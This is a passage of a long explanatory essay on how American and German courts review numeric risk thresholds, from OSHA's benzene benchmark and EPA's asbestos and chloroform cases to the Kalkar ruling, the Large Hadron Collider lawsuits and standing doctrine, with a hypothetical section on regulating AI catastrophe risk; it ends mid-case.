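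OSHA also compared the cancer risk from chromium with the risk of fatal accidents at work, to show that it was not regulating a risk of the size found in almost any job. Even at the new limit, the range of estimated cancer risk overlapped the risk of a fatal accident in mining and clearly exceeded the risk in manufacturing.

Eleven years later, in the silica case, the D.C. Circuit described Stevens's example as a "guidepost" that OSHA follows. When industry argued that brick workers faced less danger than others, the judges replied that the risk still exceeded "the Supreme Court's 0.1 percent benchmark". They were referring to a study in which 1.4 percent of brick workers had small abnormalities on their X-rays, most likely from silicosis. Silicosis is a serious disease, but Stevens was writing about a one in a thousand chance of death, and the judges did not explain why the same number should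 apply to an illness.

The benchmark had little effect on the rest of the silica case. Five studies implied between 60 and 773 cases of silicosis per 1,000 workers at the old limit, and the judges upheld OSHA's finding because even the lowest estimate was enough to support it. OSHA had difficulty earlier with formaldehyde because some of its risk estimates were above one in a thousand and others were below.

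### One in ten thousand for air pollution

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) arrived at a different number after its own dispute in the D.C. Circuit. The Clean Air Act required it to limit hazardous air pollutants with "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". EPA had relied on cost and technology when it withdrew a plan to tighten its limits on vinyl chloride, a carcinogenic gas from plastics factories. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that EPA had to ban emissions altogether because nobody knew of a safe dose.

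In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1987), which lawyers call the Vinyl Chloride case, the court rejected both positions. Relying on Benzene, Judge Bork wrote that "safe" does not mean free of risk. He held that EPA must first decide what risk is acceptable, without considering cost or technology. It must then add a margin of safety, and at that stage it may consider both. He did not say what level of risk was acceptable.

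In 1989, EPA said it would ordinarily accept a lifetime cancer risk of up to about one in 10,000 for the most exposed person, assuming 70 years of exposure, and would then try to bring as many people as possible below about one in a million. Congress added a reference to this policy to the Clean Air Act in 1990.

Per year of exposure, OSHA's number is about 16 times EPA's. EPA treats one in 10,000 as a flexible ceiling on the risk it leaves in place, while OSHA has no such ceiling. On OSHA's estimates, someone who works for 45 years at the chromium limit faces 100 to 450 times the lifetime risk that EPA would ordinarily accept for the factory's neighbours.

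### Risks too small to count

Under the *de minimis* doctrine, courts usually let an agency ignore trivial matters even when a statute contains no exception for them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied on this doctrine to approve two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, that had caused cancer in laboratory animals. It estimated the lifetime risk to people at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. But a provision known as the Delaney Clause prohibits any colour additive that the FDA finds to "induce cancer in man or animal". The agency's way round this, set out in a Justice Department brief, was to argue that a substance with only a *de minimis* risk does not "induce" cancer.

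Three months after the Vinyl Chloride case, the D.C. Circuit struck down both approvals in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) because the clause left no room for such an exception. If all 240 million Americans at the time had faced the orange dye's risk, the expected number of cancers would have been about 0.013. As recently as January 2025, the FDA applied the clause to revoke its approval of Red No. 3 in food because the dye causes cancer in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism does not occur in humans.

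Many risks are neither significant nor *de minimis*. Suppose a chemical gives each worker a one in 20,000 lifetime chance of fatal cancer. Following its usual practice, OSHA might well not call that risk significant. Among a million workers, though, it would cause 50 deaths, which few people would call trivial.

The burden of justification also differs. OSHA must prove that a risk is significant before it acts, whereas an agency that invokes *de minimis* asks to be excused from acting where a statute otherwise requires it to. If OSHA fails to prove that a risk is significant, that does not show the risk is trivial. In the asbestos case, *de minimis* described the benefit of an extra precaution, and a precaution can have a trivial benefit even when the danger is large.

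### Whether the Supreme Court set the number

The Supreme Court did not fix one in a thousand as the legal standard, although the D.C. Circuit's phrase about a Supreme Court benchmark suggests that it did. Only three Justices joined the passage containing the number, which was given as an example. In the silica case, the D.C. Circuit noted that a majority of the Court had since endorsed the requirement of a significant risk in Cotton Dust, but no majority has endorsed the number. The number matters because OSHA adopted it and lower courts expect OSHA to reason consistently with it.

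If OSHA has decent evidence of a risk above one in a thousand, a court is unlikely to overturn its finding that the risk is significant. In the asbestos case, the judges said they probably could not reject such a finding for a risk of 1.64 deaths per 1,000. But none of these rulings establishes that a risk of one in 2,000, or even one in 10,000, is too small to regulate. Stevens left that judgement to OSHA in the first instance, so the agency could adopt a lower threshold if it gave good reasons.

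OSHA could also try to adopt a higher threshold, but it would have to explain why it was abandoning a position it had held since the 1980s. The D.C. Circuit insisted on that kind of explanation in the formaldehyde case. OSHA had refused to protect the pay of workers who had to leave their jobs because of the gas, although it had given such protection in earlier standards, and the court sent the decision back as an unexplained "swerve".

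## Judicial review of numeric limits and cost-benefit findings

Every federal agency must meet the requirement to explain its decisions that OSHA failed to meet over formaldehyde. In what lawyers call hard-look review, the court checks whether the agency examined the evidence and the alternatives and gave reasons for its choice, not whether the choice was the best one.

### The airbag case

The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983), which reviewed an agency's withdrawal of a safety rule. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts, which protect people without any action on their part. It assumed that 60 percent of new cars would have airbags, and estimated that the devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. By 1981 manufacturers planned to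 fit about 99 percent of cars with automatic belts, most of which owners could permanently detach. NHTSA decided that it could no longer predict any real increase in belt use, and it dropped the $1 billion requirement.

All nine Justices found the decision arbitrary because NHTSA had ignored airbags. If detachable belts would not work, the obvious response was to require airbags, and the agency had not discussed that option. Five Justices also rejected its reasoning about belts. Surveys showed that drivers with automatic belts wore them more than twice as often as drivers with manual ones. The cars in those surveys would not start unless the belt was fastened, and the Court left NHTSA to decide how far the results applied to other cars. But the agency had not considered that people might leave automatic belts attached out of inertia, since the belts keep working until somebody detaches them.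 The other four Justices thought NHTSA had adequately explained its reasoning about belts.

The Court said a rule is usually arbitrary if the agency relies on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to be a product of expertise. Judges may not supply reasons the agency did not give. An agency may act despite serious uncertainty, but it cannot justify its action merely by citing "substantial uncertainty."

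NHTSA had to reconsider. According to the Justice Department, the government then adopted a new requirement and phased it in over four years from September 1986. Two insurance bodies used hard-look review here to challenge a repeal, although people often describe it as a tool for industry to fight regulation. The Court said that any presumption is against unexplained changes of policy, whether they tighten or loosen regulation.

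### Predictions at the frontier of science

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. NRDC* in the same month. Agencies cite the case when they want judges to defer to their scientific judgments. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would never leak, though it admitted that this was uncertain. Its staff had estimated that a meteor large enough to damage the storage site would hit a given square kilometre once in 50 trillion years, and that a geological fault would break through one possible site once in 25 billion years.

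The Court upheld the assumption without dissent. Justice O'Connor wrote that when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science", a reviewing court must generally be "at its most deferential".

That phrase is better known than the rest of her reasoning. She also relied on the assumption's limited purpose, which was to help license individual plants, not to choose a burial site. The assumption was also only one entry in a table that overstated other risks, for instance by assuming that all the radioactive gases in spent fuel would escape before the repository was sealed. The NRC had disclosed the uncertainties, and nobody seriously disputed its view that the waste would probably stay in place. An agency that based an entire ban on one contested prediction would therefore get less support from the case than the phrase suggests.

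The two rulings are compatible because the NRC had made a prediction and explained it, whereas NHTSA had no analysis of airbags for a court to defer to. *Environmental Decisionmaking*, an article that uses the nuclear waste litigation as an example, argues against giving agencies special deference on such questions. Separately, it argues against handing technical issues to special institutions, because standards of proof in environmental decisions mix technical judgements with ethical choices. If that is right, a judge who defers to an agency's whole decision as science also defers to the agency's ethical choices.

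When an agency sets a numeric limit, a court checks whether the agency applied the test in the statute, used data that represent the people at risk, used a model suited to deriving its estimate from those data, considered the obvious alternatives, and gave an explanation that supports the limit it chose.

### Ten thousand years at Yucca Mountain

Congress wanted to bury up to 70,000 tons of nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. It told EPA to set radiation standards "based upon and consistent with" the advice of the National Academy of Sciences. EPA capped the dose to a highly exposed nearby resident at 15 millirem a year. If each sievert of radiation adds about 5 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer, as is commonly assumed, exposure at that limit adds a risk of about one in 130,000 each year, or one in 1,900 over 70 years.

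The dose cap applied for 10,000 years, after which the Department of Energy only had to calculate the doses and publish them. But according to Public Citizen, one of the groups that sued, the Academy had recommended protection through the time of peak risk. The Las Vegas Sun's *Yucca court ruling set to take effect* put the recommended period at perhaps 300,000 years.

In *Nuclear Energy Institute v. EPA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit held that the 10,000-year period violated the statute. Congress had required EPA's standard to be consistent with the Academy's advice, and the advice did not support that period, so the court did not have to decide how long a society owes protection to its descendants. If the Act had only told EPA to protect public health, the agency would have had much more room to defend 10,000 years as a policy choice. EPA's 2008 replacement rule kept the 15-millirem limit for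 the first 10,000 years and added a 100-millirem limit from then up to a million years.

The government had also questioned whether anyone could sue over harm so far in the future. The D.C. Circuit held that a man who lived and worked 18 miles from the site could. The plan to bury the waste near him was a sufficient injury, even though radiation might take thousands of years to reach his community's water.

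### A cancer estimate from 240 rats

In *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, examined the data and modelling behind a ban on a foam insulation that gave off formaldehyde. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which had issued the ban, fed a computer model with gas measurements from 1,164 insulated homes and results from the rat experiment that OSHA later used. The CPSC estimated that living in an insulated home for nine years increased a person's risk of cancer by between 0 and 51 in a million.

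In Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission (1983), the Fifth Circuit struck down the CPSC's ban on urea-formaldehyde foam insulation, writing that "to make precise estimates, precise data are required." The CPSC wanted to estimate the risk in an average home, but 827 of the 1,164 homes in its data belonged to people who had complained about the insulation. The only cancer data in its risk model came from the rats given the highest dose, 103 of 240 of which developed tumours.

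The complaint about the homes was a good one. A Canadian study found an average of 0.054 ppm of formaldehyde in insulated homes that had been the subject of inquiries, 0.040 ppm in insulated homes chosen at random, and 0.034 ppm in homes without the foam. On those figures, studying the first group would make the foam's contribution look more than three times as large as it was. (The CPSC replied that the study ignored how long ago the foam had gone in, which matters because the gas fades.)

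The court's complaint about the rat study was weaker. The court said that 20 more or 20 fewer tumours would have altered the risk estimate "drastically". On a straight-line extrapolation, they would have changed it by about a fifth, from 51 in a million to 61 or 41. The experiment was also large for its field, where researchers typically use about 50 animals of each sex at each dose. Extrapolating from rats exposed to 14.3 ppm to people exposed to less than 0.1 ppm introduced much more uncertainty, and the court expressly left most of the arguments about that step undecided.

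Industry pointed to eleven studies of about 10,000 workers, none of which found a significant increase in cancer. The judges agreed with the CPSC that these results proved little. A risk of 51 in a million would produce only about half an extra case of cancer among 10,000 people.

The CPSC asked for a rehearing, alleging serious factual and legal errors. According to the CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted*, the Solicitor General then declined to appeal and the ban ended, although he assured the agency that he did not disagree with the ban's merit. Six years later the D.C. Circuit faulted OSHA for dismissing cautious risk estimates based on the same rat data. The two cases involved different statutes and different courts. The Fifth Circuit read "substantial evidence" in the consumer safety law as requiring closer scrutiny than the ordinary test, which is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's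 later remark that the threshold for substantial evidence is not high.

### Zero chloroform

An agency can also fail judicial review by being more cautious than its own findings allow. Chlorine kills germs in drinking water but leaves traces of chloroform, which causes cancer in rodents at high doses. EPA must set a health goal for each contaminant at a level that causes no known or expected harm, with a margin of safety. It then sets an enforceable limit as close to that goal as is feasible.

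By 1998, EPA had concluded that chloroform causes cancer only above a certain dose, because it does so by killing cells that the body must then replace. A limit based on cancer alone came to 600 parts per billion, including a thousandfold safety margin. EPA halved that to 300 to prevent liver damage. It still set the goal at zero, saying it needed to consult its science advisers further before abandoning a long-held policy.

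In *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. E.P.A.* (2000), the D.C. Circuit rejected EPA's goal of zero chloroform in drinking water, because the statute requires the "best available" science and the agency had openly overridden it. The judges noted that better evidence might always turn up later, and that "available" cannot mean expected. EPA was also reconsidering how much of people's exposure comes from water, which could have lowered its earlier proposed goal of 300 parts per billion to 70. The judges thought this doubt might justify 70, the bottom of the range, but not a number outside it. EPA later settled on 70.

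The chloroform ruling leaves agencies wide latitude to be cautious within the range their evidence supports, and courts can uphold a limit based on old science if the agency has rechecked it. In *City of Waukesha v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2003), the D.C. Circuit reviewed limits on radioactive material in drinking water. The challengers argued that the limits relied on outdated methods and protected people unevenly. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the court accepted the old limits because EPA had tested them against the latest federal guidance, and it agreed with EPA that the limits did not have to protect everyone equally.

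### Putting a price on the benefit

Some statutes also require an agency to show that a rule is worth its cost. The foam insulation case used a test from *Aqua Slide 'N' Dive v. CPSC* (1978), under which the severity of an injury multiplied by its likelihood must outweigh "the harm the regulation imposes upon manufacturers and consumers". *Aqua Slide* concerned the CPSC's first product standard, which required warning signs and a ladder chain on swimming pool slides because a few people had been paralysed after sliding head first into shallow water. One estimate put the risk at about one in ten million. The Fifth Circuit took the injury seriously but struck down both requirements, because the CPSC had little evidence that they would prevent accidents and had not properly considered how alarming signs would affect sales.

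The same court applied similar reasoning to a much bigger killer in the Fifth Circuit's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). In 1989 EPA banned almost all asbestos products under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the first time it had used the Act's main power to ban a dangerous substance, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The Act covered "unreasonable" risks and told EPA to choose the least burdensome adequate remedy. The figures before the court, over 13 years, were these:

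| Ban | Lives saved | Cost ($ million) | Cost per life ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos pipe | 3 | 128 to 227 | 43 to 76 |
| Shingles | 0.32 | 23 to 34 | 72 to 106 |
| Roof coatings | 3.33 | 46 to 181 | 14 to 54 |
| Whole rule | 148 to 202 | 450 to 800 | about 2 to 5 |

The judges thought EPA's willingness to spend tens of millions of dollars to save a third of a life showed that its economic review was meaningless. They remarked that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than a dozen people over the same 13 years, about twice as many as the first three bans would save. But they did not name a maximum price for saving a life.

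Judged as a whole, the rule would have looked quite reasonable. Quimbee's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* makes it look far worse than it was by giving the three lives saved by the pipe ban as the benefit of the entire rule. Most of the benefit came from replacing asbestos in brakes, and the court rejected that part for a different reason. EPA had not adequately studied whether cars with other brakes would stop as well, so the court could not tell whether the ban would save more people from cancer than it would kill in road accidents. EPA had also compared a total ban with doing nothing and given too little attention to intermediate measures such as labels and partial restrictions.

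Congress responded 25 years later, in 2016, by requiring EPA to decide without considering cost whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. If it does, EPA must restrict it until the risk is no longer unreasonable. EPA still considers cost when choosing among restrictions, but it no longer has to choose the "least burdensome" one. In March 2024, it used the new law to ban chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported.

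The statute determines whether an agency may consider cost. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), industry wanted EPA to weigh compliance costs when it set national limits on ozone and soot. The Clean Air Act told EPA to set limits "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety, and the Supreme Court unanimously held that this ruled out cost. Justice Scalia wrote that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes", meaning that it would not have introduced so important a factor through vague language. The Court also rejected a claim that Congress had delegated too much power, noting that it had never required a statute to specify how much of a harm is too much.

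Another part of the same Act led to the opposite result in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015). Congress had told EPA to regulate toxic emissions from power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary". EPA made that finding without considering cost, which it planned to consider later when it set the limits. It estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year. The measurable benefits of cutting the toxic pollutants were $4 million to $6 million a year, but reductions in other pollutants brought the total to between $37 billion and $90 billion. Five Justices held that no reasonable reading of "appropriate" lets an agency ignore cost when deciding whether to regulate. But they did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis, and they left open whether the benefits from other pollutants counted. Justice Kagan replied for the four dissenters that EPA had considered costs repeatedly at later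 stages, when it could measure them better.

### What changed in 2024 and 2025

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended forty years of *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. If a statute uses the phrase "unreasonable risk", the court will determine whether that phrase permits an agency to ignore cost, or to count deaths across a population instead of considering each person's chance of dying.

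The ruling did not change how courts review an agency's factual findings and policy choices. The Court noted that the Administrative Procedure Act still calls for deference on those matters, and that Congress can still give agencies discretion by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". It also left in place earlier decisions that had relied on *Chevron*. Courts therefore defer to an agency's estimate of cancer deaths as much as before, but they may defer less to its view of how many deaths its statute allows.

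In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference on how far an environmental impact study must reach and how much detail it needs. The D.C. Circuit had faulted a federal board for approving an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah without studying the oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. The law on impact studies only requires agencies to study a project's effects and never forbids the project itself. Courts still have a firmer standard to enforce when a statute requires a safe limit or a rule whose benefits justify its costs.

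### Does review slow rulemaking?

Critics say that the threat of defeat in court makes agencies spend years padding their records or give up on rules altogether, a problem they call ossification. Their best example is the Fifth Circuit's asbestos decision. According to Rothschild (2024), the Toxic Substances Control Act was long considered a dead letter after that decision, and EPA never again tried to ban a chemical under that version of the law. *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (Mashaw and Harfst, 1990) describes a similar retreat at NHTSA, which, after losing in court, turned from writing safety standards to ordering recalls.

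The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 58 significant OSHA standards in *Multiple Challenges Lengthen OSHA's Standard Setting* (2012). The standards took more than seven years to issue on average, and one took 19. The experts it interviewed attributed the delays to the standard of judicial review, extra procedures and changing priorities.

Other researchers have found little sign of a general slowdown. Yackee and Yackee, in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), studied decades of Interior Department rules and concluded that the department still issued many rules fairly quickly. Pierce replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that most of those rules were too minor to attract a lawsuit, so they could not show what happens to major ones. Jordan's *Ossification Revisited* (2000) looked at rules that the D.C. Circuit sent back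 between 1985 and 1995, and found that agencies usually achieved their aims in the end.

These findings can all be true. Most rules never face a serious challenge, and an agency that loses can often repair its explanation, as NHTSA did with airbags. Judicial review mainly burdens ambitious rules that rely on uncertain science and are expensive for companies able to sue. Studies of how quickly agencies make rules also miss any rule that an agency never proposed. The asbestos case is strong evidence that one defeat can deter an agency from proposing rules, but the statute was unusually demanding, so the case is weaker evidence about agencies with simpler instructions.

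### A hypothetical limit on AI risk

Suppose Congress tells an agency to prevent "unreasonable risk" to the public from AI, and the agency forbids companies to deploy any model whose estimated yearly chance of causing 1,000 deaths exceeds one in 10,000. A developer whose model fails the test goes to court.

The judges would start with the statute. A model exactly at the limit causes 0.1 expected deaths a year. Spread over 340 million Americans, that is an individual risk of one in 3.4 billion a year, or about one in 76 million over 45 years. OSHA's threshold of one in a thousand is some 75,000 times higher. A court that read "unreasonable risk" as the risk to each person would strike the rule down. The agency could defend the rule more easily if the Act mentioned catastrophes or total deaths.

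The ban would be harder to defend if the Act required the agency to balance costs and benefits. At $13 million a life, close to the figure American agencies use, preventing 0.1 deaths a year is worth $1.3 million. If keeping the model off the market cost developers and users $1 billion a year, the ban would have to prevent about 77 expected deaths a year to break even, which corresponds to a 7.7 percent yearly chance of the disaster. The agency could argue that deaths in a single disaster are worse than the same number of scattered deaths, and under *Michigan* it could choose how to account for that. But the asbestos decision suggests that some judges would distrust a benefit the agency could not measure. The agency would avoid this problem under a statute that excludes cost, like the one in *Whitman*.

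No known AI accident has killed 1,000 people, but that is almost no evidence that the chance of one is below one in 10,000 a year. To show that with 95 percent confidence, researchers would need about 30,000 years of operation without one, added up across comparable models. The agency would therefore have to rely on laboratory tests and expert opinion. If the tests deliberately searched for the worst behaviour, the developer would compare them to the complaint homes, because such tests show what can go wrong but not how often.

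To turn test results into a yearly probability, the agency would need a model of how a disaster happens. It might multiply the chances that someone tries to misuse the system, that the safeguards fail, that the system gives decisive help, and that the attack then succeeds. If experts could place each of these only within a tenfold range, the highest estimate would be 10,000 times the lowest. The estimates could range from one in a million to one in 100, with the legal limit in the middle.

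The burden of proof would then decide nearly every case. The agency could ban hardly any models if it had to show that they exceeded the limit, and developers could deploy hardly any if they had to show that their models fell below it. Congress can assign the burden to either side. At Yucca Mountain, the Department of Energy had to demonstrate a reasonable expectation of meeting the dose limits. If Congress doesn't assign the burden, the Benzene plurality's approach would leave it on the agency.

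The airbag case would require the agency to discuss obvious alternatives, such as releasing the model only to vetted users or with its most dangerous functions disabled. The agency would also have to consider what customers would use instead of the model, just as EPA should have studied the brakes that would replace asbestos ones.

The agency would also need to explain the rule better. Agencies may choose round numbers if they give reasons, but this rule, read literally, has odd results. It forbids a model with a one in 9,000 chance of killing 1,000 people (0.11 expected deaths) but allows one with a one in 20,000 chance of killing a million (50 expected deaths). Ten permitted models, each at the limit, would together bring the yearly chance of such a disaster to about one in 1,000.

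The agency could fix that by redrafting, but the estimate for each model would remain the weakest part of the rule because the data it needs are missing. *Baltimore Gas* gives agency predictions some protection, but the NRC used its prediction as a minor input to licensing, whereas here a single number would decide whether a company could sell its product. The agency would have a better chance if it banned models that showed dangerous capabilities in specified tests and lacked specified safeguards, and used the one-in-10,000 figure only to explain how strict those requirements should be. A court could then check whether the requirements were a reasonable response to the danger, without deciding whether one model's risk was one in 9,000 or one in 11,000.

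## Very unlikely catastrophes in court

The choice between individual and aggregate risk matters most for very unlikely disasters. If a project has a one in a thousand chance of killing a million people, and the risk is spread evenly over the world's eight billion people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths, but each person's risk is only one in eight million.

That individual risk is 8,000 times below OSHA's threshold and 800 times below EPA's ceiling for air pollution. An agency that compares costs with benefits would instead count the expected deaths and, at $13 million per life, value preventing the accident at $13 billion. But counting only total deaths can give too little weight to a high risk borne by a few people. At the same value per life, removing a one in a thousand risk to each of 200 workers would justify spending at most $2.6 million, although OSHA would consider each worker's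 risk significant.

### Kalkar and the residual risk

German constitutional law deals with the scale of a disaster more directly. In 1972 the authorities granted a first construction permit for a nuclear power station at Kalkar with a fast-breeder reactor, which is designed to make more plutonium fuel than it uses. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. An appeal court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology and referred the question to the constitutional court.

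Germany's Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld this wording because rigid rules would hold back both technology and safety. By referring to scientific knowledge, Parliament had chosen a standard that changes with the science and is stricter than generally recognised technical rules, which are easy for judges to identify but lag behind new developments. The judges read the Act as requiring the probability of an accident to be as low as possible, and lower the more serious the possible harm.

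The judges accepted that no precaution makes an accident impossible, and held that citizens must bear the residual risk (*Restrisiko*) as part of living in a technological society. The court later cited Kalkar as requiring that science and technology have "practically excluded" a disaster of apocalyptic size. It has never turned that phrase into a number. A rule that held expected deaths constant would require an accident that kills a million people to be a million times less likely than one that kills one person, but the judges did not adopt that ratio or any other.

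Rybski notes that the court has applied the idea of residual risk consistently since 1978, though the idea remains controversial. According to *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, a history of the project, the builders finished the reactor in 1985, but the state's governing party opposed nuclear power and the plant never got its operating permit, so it never ran. The project ended in 1991. The court had left the decision on breeder reactors to politicians, who tolerated less risk than the constitution allowed.

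### The collider in the German courts

CERN, the European physics organisation near Geneva, built the Large Hadron Collider to smash protons together at almost the speed of light. Under one theory of gravity, the collisions could create tiny black holes. A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 km away, feared that such a black hole could destroy the Earth, in the worst case within five years. Germany is a member of CERN, so she asked the courts to make the German government press for a limit on the collider's energy until somebody had disproved the danger empirically.

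Most physicists thought the danger had been ruled out. They expected any such black hole to evaporate at once. They also thought that one that lasted would be harmless, because cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions in the atmosphere throughout the Earth's history without harm, and because dense objects such as neutron stars could not exist if tiny black holes could destroy them.

The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) refused to take her case but accepted much of her legal argument in its order. In the court's view, the greater the potential harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If a catastrophe is a comprehensible possibility that scientists discuss, or that experts cannot completely exclude, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state is taking part in the dangerous activity, it must stop. Only hypothetical dangers that do not raise reasonable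 doubt of this kind count as residual risk.

She lost because she had not made a coherent case that the danger existed. By her own account, parts of her theory were unpublished and not worked out even in outline. She could not make up for this by demanding that the government refute her, and the size of the feared disaster did not excuse her from making the case. The judges reasoned that otherwise anyone could stop any experiment by devising a warning to fit it. Kalkar was different because everyone agreed that the reactor would contain deadly radioactivity, and the dispute was about whether engineers could control it.

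A danger that experts "cannot completely exclude" is hard to distinguish from a merely hypothetical one, and the court left most of that judgement to the government. Judges check whether officials considered the tenable scientific views and carried out a risk analysis, but they do not decide which scientists are right.

### The collider in the American courts

Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii in March 2008. Besides black holes, they feared the collider could produce a magnetic monopole that would set off a runaway reaction, or a "strangelet" that would convert the planet into the same kind of matter. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an impact study before any "major Federal action" that significantly affects the environment.

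In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), Chief Judge Helen Gillmor of the federal district court in Hawaii dismissed a suit over the Large Hadron Collider because the collider was not a "major federal action" under the National Environmental Policy Act. The United States had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, about 9 percent, and had a non-voting seat on CERN's council. Gillmor never had to decide whether the collider was dangerous. If the United States had paid for most of it and controlled it, the claim would have met this requirement with the same evidence of danger. The claimants had also invoked the European precautionary principle, which allows action before the science is settled, but it was not part of American law.

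Wagner appealed. The Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which represented a group of physicists including two Nobel laureates, reports that they filed a brief complaining that the claimants had misread the physicists' earlier submission as support. In August 2010 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed the case on a different ground. The ruling, reproduced in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), found that Wagner had alleged at most "potential adverse consequences", not a "credible threat of harm".

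### When the experts have a stake

The American government's evidence that the collider was safe included a report by CERN's own safety assessment group. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the law professor Eric Johnson describes this reliance on insiders as a general problem. Often the only people qualified to judge a cutting-edge experiment are involved in it, and they may need knowledge that only the experiment can supply. When they calculate a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that they have made a mistake can matter far more than the figure.

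Suppose physicists put the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that their reasoning is wrong, and the risk would then be one in a thousand, the overall risk is about one in ten million:

(1/10,000 × 1/1,000) + 1/1,000,000,000 ≈ 1/10,000,000

That is 100 times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

Johnson's earlier article, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), considers what happens when claimants ask for a preliminary injunction, which halts an activity before trial. Some courts have granted one where the claimant raised serious questions and would suffer far more from a refusal than the defendant would from an order. An order to stop CERN's collider would have idled thousands of workers, but refusing one risked the loss of the Earth, a harm so large that it would outweigh the harm to CERN even if it were extremely improbable.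 Even if stopping the collider had wasted its entire construction cost, it would have been worth stopping for any chance of destruction above one in 18 million, with eight billion lives at risk and each valued at $13 million. A hearing might come ten days after the suit begins, so a judge would have very little time to learn the particle physics involved.

Johnson therefore wants judges to decide how far to trust the safety assessment, without trying to settle the physics themselves. A judge can ask whether the underlying theory is well established, whether the work was careful, and whether money, careers or loyalty to colleagues could have influenced the result. Courts are suited to this because judges routinely assess biased witnesses. But learning that an expert is biased does not give a judge a better estimate of the risk. Some safety arguments also depend little on who makes them. For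 example, physicists with no connection to CERN could check the cosmic-ray argument.

### Who may sue over a risk

The Ninth Circuit dismissed Wagner's appeal for lack of standing. To have standing in an American federal court, a claimant must show an actual or imminent concrete injury, caused by the defendant's conduct, that a ruling would probably remedy. This is difficult for someone who has so far only been exposed to a risk.

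The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) is the best-known case in which a small risk of harm was enough to give a plaintiff standing to sue. EPA had allowed farmers and others to keep using some methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) said its members would face more ultraviolet radiation. Its expert predicted that this use would cause more than 10 deaths and 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers.

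The judges at first dismissed the challenge, finding the yearly risk to NRDC's members trivial and, in the words of the Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), "too speculative". They changed their minds after EPA's own expert said a lifetime figure was more appropriate. Each person's added lifetime chance of nonfatal skin cancer was one in 200,000 by an industry estimate, or one in 129,000 by EPA's. Spread over 70 years, the industry figure is one in 14 million a year.

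The court inferred that two to four of NRDC's nearly half a million members would get cancer because of the rule. That brings aggregate risk into a test that is supposed to concern a particular person's injury. A local group with 500 members could expect only 0.0025 to 0.004 cancers, although each member would face the same danger. The judges expressly declined to say whether a numerical test was right at all, so one in 200,000 is not a threshold. (NRDC then lost on the merits.)

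Sturkie and Logan (2011) examined four later rulings by the same court and found that its treatment of increased risk varied with the type of case. Judge Sentelle, who soon became the court's chief judge, repeatedly criticised claims based on increased risk.

The U.S. Supreme Court then tightened the rule in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups had challenged a surveillance law because they feared that the government would intercept their conversations with people abroad. Five Justices held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and rejected the challengers' argument because it relied on a chain of guesses about what officials would do. They acknowledged in a footnote, however, that a "substantial risk" had sometimes been enough. Justice Breyer, dissenting, cited the D.C. Circuit's methyl bromide ruling among cases that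 had accepted less than certainty. Later that year, the Ninth Circuit still found that NRDC had standing in *NRDC v. EPA* (2013), a dispute over the risk to small children from a pesticide called AGS-20.

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that whether people can sue over a risk also depends on the remedy they seek. A credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list that included terrorists. It sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses during the period in question, and only those people could claim damages for the false reports. The other 6,332 had faced a risk that their reports would be sent, but that risk alone did not support damages. The Court accepted that a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can support an injunction. People who live through a near miss therefore usually cannot claim damages in federal court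 for the danger alone.

### Nuclear neighbours and the liability cap

People living near two planned nuclear plants in the Carolinas instead challenged the Price-Anderson Act, which limited total liability for a nuclear accident to $560 million. A federal trial judge agreed in *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977), holding that the cap allowed the destruction of property without compensation and irrationally put the cost of accidents on a few citizens.

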